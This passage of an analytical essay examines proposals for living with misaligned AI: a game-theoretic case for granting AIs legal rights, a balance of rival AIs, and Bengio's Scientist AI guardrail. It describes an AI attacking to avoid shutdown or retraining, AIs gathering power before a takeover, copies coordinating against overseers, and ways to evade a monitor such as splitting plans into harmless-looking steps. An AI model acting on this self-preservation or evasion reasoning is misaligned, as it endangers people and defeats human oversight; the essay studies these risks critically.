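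Lopez wants the whole arrangement to be a Schelling point, an option that people choose when they can't communicate because each expects the others to choose it. In Lopez's example, members of a group get separated in the dark and all walk towards a lighthouse because it is the obvious place to meet, even though it may not be the best one. An AI unsure whether to trust humans and other AIs might settle on existing law for the same reason.

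In his LessWrong comment, Lopez describes the Schelling point as a Nash equilibrium that any AI would prefer to endless war with humans. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice. A game can have several such equilibria, and a Schelling point helps players arrive at the same one, but it can't make peace the better choice if an AI would gain more by attacking. Lopez draws on Salib and Goldstein to argue that an AI would benefit from peace.

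### Why both sides would attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* treats humans and a misaligned AI as two players in a game. Under current law, the AI is the property of the company that made it. If 40 per cent of its goals overlap with the company's, and 80 per cent of a replacement's would, the company will want to replace it. The AI has a reason to resist, and the police and courts would side with the company. If the AI killed only the executive who tried to shut it down, it would then have to fight everyone else. Each side therefore has a reason to make its first attack decisive.

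For humans, "attacking" includes switching the AI off or retraining it. "Ignoring" means leaving the other side alone. Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, but their order reflects assumptions, for example that striking first is better than being caught defending.

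Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects humans to switch it off. Humans could instead give it a right not to be deleted. They would still make it work for them, but would treat it well enough that it preferred obeying to fighting. With the payoffs in the table, the AI would have to get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, or humans would do better to leave it alone. This is possible if they have 5,000 to divide, but not if a successful attack is worth only 3,999, although the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that the AI would believe a promise of better treatment, since humans would have to give something up for every improvement.

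### How trade changes the payoffs

They propose giving AIs the same basic private rights that companies have: to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Humans and AIs could then make ordinary bargains. For example, a company might give an AI some computing time for the AI's own projects in return for a vaccine. A contract not to attack would be useless, though, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it.

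A single bargain is also a prisoner's dilemma if nobody can enforce it. Each side is tempted to take what the other offers and give nothing in return. Contract law removes the temptation, because courts can make whoever cheats pay. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns. The right to sue stops people from threatening to destroy it unless it accepts their terms.

In the model, each completed bargain is worth 3 to each side. This looks tiny next to the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack happens only once and the bargains can continue:

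3 × 1,667 = 5,001.

After 1,667 bargains, both sides have gained more from trade than either could have gained from war. Peace is then a Nash equilibrium, but so is war, because a player who expects an attack should still attack first. Lopez's lighthouse is useful here because laws that protect AIs' contracts could show each side that the other intends to trade.

The model makes the future look too safe. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means giving less weight to later gains, and say in a footnote that including it would generally just require more rounds. That is wrong if the discount is large enough. Suppose there is a probability q after each round that trade breaks down for good. The expected value of trading is then

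3 ÷ q,

which is more than 5,000 only if q is below 0.06 per cent. If a round lasts a day, the AI must think that the chance of a breakdown within a year is less than about 20 per cent. Above that, attacking pays better however long the game might last. Governments change more often than that, and AI companies replace their models every few months.

A worked example in the appendix has a related problem. Each side gets 4 points per round of trade and 10 for a successful attack, so three rounds of trade earn 12, more than an attack. But the example assumes an AI would end up with only 10 if it traded twice and then attacked. If it kept the 8 points from trading, it would have 18, and humans who foresaw this would attack earlier. The main model avoids this problem because neither side knows which round will be the last, but it still requires the AI to expect, every day, that future trade is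 worth more than attacking now.

There is some evidence that trade promotes peace between humans. *AI Rights for Human Safety* cites a study that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and went to war anyway. In all these cases, both sides needed other people, whereas an AI might eventually be able to do without humans entirely.

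### When rights stop helping

Salib and Goldstein sort AIs by power. Humans can reliably control a low-power AI, so it has nothing to gain by attacking. A high-power AI can reliably defeat humanity while losing little, and it needs nothing from us. They argue that if the first AI people consider giving rights to is already this strong, we will die whether or not we grant them.

The rights are meant for moderate-power AIs, which could do catastrophic damage but would also risk a great deal by fighting. Salib and Goldstein include most roughly human-level AIs in this category, and say even a superintelligence might belong there if it still gained from trade or had something to lose in a war. Unlike Lopez, they think people could still bargain with some superintelligences that had already formed.

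Salib and Goldstein also accept that rights could make things worse. A moderate-power AI might trade peacefully, use the profits to become a high-power one and then attack. Humans would then lose a war they might have won if it had come earlier. Herd made this objection on LessWrong, warning that rights might only give a misaligned AI time to gather resources. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights the AI would have attacked anyway, so at worst rights delay the war and make it deadlier.

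Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how likely the AI is to defeat humans with rights and without them. Suppose the AI is certain to attack without rights and has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Granting rights then reduces the danger only if the chance that the AI will later become unbeatable and turn on humans is below 30 per cent. If the AI had only a 50 per cent chance of attacking without rights, the limit would be 15 per cent. The case for rights is therefore weaker if misaligned AIs would often submit to being switched off, or if people would usually catch them in time.

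*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes pairing AIs' rights with duties meant to stop them from becoming too powerful. An AI could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence. It would have no right to copy itself freely and no general right to privacy, and it might have to give regulators copies of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The penalties would be severe, because a small step towards unbeatable power can be very dangerous even if it does no immediate harm. These rules are sensible, but enforcing them requires inspectors who understand what the AIs are doing, which may be hardest with the AIs that have the most to hide.

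Salib and Goldstein also want humans to invest in defence. An emergency off switch that works only some of the time would still make an attack riskier for an AI. So would a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips after an AI takeover, since losing the chips would harm an AI far more than it would harm most people. This complicates Lopez's distinction between preventing Zeus and defending against it, because his kind of prevention works better if human defences make an attack risky for an AI.

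### Would AIs own everything?

Herd first asked whether, under the proposal, AIs with property rights would soon own all the property. Lopez admits in his newsletter that rights for AIs would make this danger worse. Goldstein and then Salib replied to Herd that humans could keep earning through comparative advantage, even if AIs became better at every job.

Their article illustrates this with Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its chips for something it valued more.

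Whether an AI has reason to trade with people depends on what it is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI that lacked chips could pay them in food or energy. An AI that lacked energy would be competing with every person for it, and Salib and Goldstein say it would have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark".

Herd objected that this is unlike ordinary trade because people can manufacture AI workers, and each new one costs only the computing it uses. I think this is his best point. Comparative advantage ensures that some trade benefits both sides, but it doesn't guarantee a wage anyone can live on. If a repair takes an AI one hour of chip time worth $2, the AI will pay a human at most $2 for the repair, even if the human needs all day. Salib and Goldstein can answer that chip time will become more valuable as AIs find better uses for it. But AIs will also need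 less of it for each job, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

Salib would accept AIs owning almost everything, because humans' small share of a vast economy could still be a lot. He compares humans to South Korea and AIs to the United States, which is richer but helped to make South Korea rich through trade.

How small a share depends on how a war would go. *AI Rights for Human Safety* imagines a war that destroys 20 per cent of the world's resources and that each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both should prefer any deal that gives them more. More generally, if the AI wins with probability p and the war destroys a fraction d, the AI won't settle for less than

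p × (1 − d).

| AI's chance of winning | Share the war destroys | Least the AI would accept | Most humans could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 28% |
| 99% | 5% | 94% | 6% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Gains from trade would improve these figures for humans. If peace made the economy twenty times larger, 6 per cent of it would be more than everything people have today. But the last row shows why no deal can restrain an unbeatable adversary that wants nothing from humans. Better human defences help in every other row, because they lower p or raise d.

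### Copies and rivals

Salib and Goldstein's model assumes a single AI. They suggest in a footnote that this may be realistic, because millions of copies that share the same goals and can coordinate act as one decision-maker. Lopez's argument requires several competing AIs, because he expects rivals to be the best protection against any one of them taking over. They could react as fast as an attack unfolds, and they would have their own reasons for not wanting a ruler.

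Madison's system relies on people needing each other to become powerful, but an AI can make its own allies by copying itself. This objection came from a LessWrong reply, almost certainly also by Herd, who carried on the same exchange. Lopez answered that copies would diverge as they had different experiences, and that a copy in danger could use inside knowledge to betray the rest. This is possible, but the attack on Hugging Face is discouraging, because hundreds of agents joined forces even though OpenAI had isolated them. Agents with the same training and task may be very good at finding each other.

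AIs from different companies might be more suspicious, and an AI planning a takeover would have trouble winning them over. It could promise them a share of the world, but no court could hold it to that promise afterwards. A peace treaty between humans and AIs is hard to trust for the same reason. However, AIs might be able to inspect each other's source code to check whether a partner will keep its word, an idea Lopez learned of from a debate between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Mark Miller. If it works, AIs could make binding deals with each other that humans couldn't join.

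It is too strict to require, as the same reply did, that the system catch every attempt at expansion, because an attempt has to stay hidden while it grows. If inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of finding a secret project each month, it would have only a

0.9³⁶ ≈ 2 per cent

chance of surviving for three years. On Earth, where a large project needs chips and electricity, such odds may be achievable for a while. They get worse if the project needs only a month, or if AIs learn to do more with less hardware. Herd's own preference was a single AI, or a small fixed group of them, that would prevent others from multiplying.

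Williawa described a dilemma in the discussion of *When the AI Dam Breaks*. If AIs are weak enough to live under human law, humans can control them without giving them rights, but those AIs couldn't stop a superintelligence. Any AIs that could stop one could also take over. He imagines a king who owns a trillion dollars' worth of gold, guarded by three men with batons, in a country of a billion very poor people. He thinks the people could and should take the gold.

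Lopez replied that humans are already that king and are offering the AIs rags, so they should offer something better. This is a reason to be generous, but it doesn't explain why the AIs would leave humans anything once the guards were useless. The dilemma misses some cases, though, because stopping a superintelligence from forming can take much less power than conquering the world. An AI that spotted a rogue project and told the authorities which building to cut off would be useful without being able to overthrow anyone. Once the rogue AI had spread across thousands of sites, williawa would probably be right.

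### Is absorbing rivals a Zeus problem?

Lopez refuses to discuss whether a superintelligence could absorb the rival AIs. That is fair if the objector means that it can absorb anything by definition. But the objection also has an ordinary version, in which one AI gets ahead, then hacks some of its rivals, buys the servers of others and makes deals with the rest. Companies and empires have grown like this without supernatural powers. A Zeus would form this way in a world of many AIs, which is what Lopez's plan is supposed to prevent. I think he uses the paradox unfairly here, because he assumes that the superintelligence already exists and so avoids the question of whether rivals could have stopped it.

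The ordinary version also has parts that people can study. Suppose there are ten equally strong AIs, and one of them doubles its strength every four months while the other nine double theirs every six. The leader matches the other nine combined after

12 × log₂ 9 ≈ 38 months.

That would give the others more than three years to act together. But if four of them side with the leader, they have half the total strength between them on the first day. How the rivals choose sides may therefore matter more than how fast the leader grows, and Lopez says little about what would hold their coalition together.

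He does want people to test such questions. In *When the AI Dam Breaks* he suggests starting small and running the game as a simulation to find out which rules fail. Researchers could let AI agents from several companies trade in a simulated economy and see whether they keep their contracts after one gets ahead. Agents that knew they were in a simulation might behave better than they would outside one, so researchers would learn more from a failure than from a success.

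### An AI that only answers questions

Lopez also hopes for help from an AI with no stake in the outcome. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would be non-agentic, explaining and predicting the world without pursuing goals in it.

A Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and a second part weighs those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, the system should keep both instead of choosing one. It should also treat a sentence in its training data as something a person wrote, which may be false. Bengio thinks chatbots can pick up human habits such as deception and self-preservation as they learn to imitate and please people, whereas a Scientist AI would be designed only to work out what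 is true.

People could use such a system for research, including on how to build safe agents, or as a guardrail. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the software would block the action if the estimate was above a limit. The guardrail wouldn't need to negotiate with the agent or offer it a share of anything. Lopez imagines a similar system watching for odd signs such as unexplained strain on the electricity grid.

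The limit would need careful design. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with less than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing serious harm, and a company's agents take a million actions a day. If every action is just under the limit, they could cause up to

1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100

serious accidents a day. An agent could also divide a dangerous plan into steps that each look harmless. The guardrail would therefore have to judge whole plans and keep a running total of the risk, which is a much harder prediction problem. Like any fixed monitor, it would also have blind spots that an agent with a copy could search for.

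Bengio has said that a guardrail should be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. That means building a very capable AI before or alongside the dangerous ones. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea, with about $30 million in initial funding. This is enough for a serious research group but far less than the leading AI companies spend. Nobody appears to have shown publicly that a Scientist AI can reliably block harmful actions by an agent as capable as the best current ones.

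People could turn even a successful Scientist AI into an agent. Someone could ask it which action would be most likely to make a company richer, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A short program could do this automatically, and the combined system would pursue a goal even though the part that answers questions has none. People would have a commercial reason to build it, since customers will often pay more for a system that does a job than for one that describes how to do it. Gwern argued in 2016 that this kind of pressure would turn AI tools into agents.

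The developers could limit the danger by keeping the system on their own computers, screening the questions and refusing requests for plans. But a few people would then control a very powerful machine, and somebody could steal it. The answers could also affect the world even if no program acts on them. If a bank asks whether it will fail and publishes the answer, a prediction of failure may cause it to fail. A system trained only to be accurate might come to favour predictions that make themselves true, unless its designers have it predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

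I still find this the most promising of the three ideas for the period before any AI is unbeatable, because it doesn't depend on a misaligned AI deciding that peace is profitable. But a guardrail protects only against agents whose owners install it. Only a law that applied to every company and government could stop them all from building a superintelligence without a guardrail, and Lopez turned to rights and rival AIs because he thought no such law would hold.
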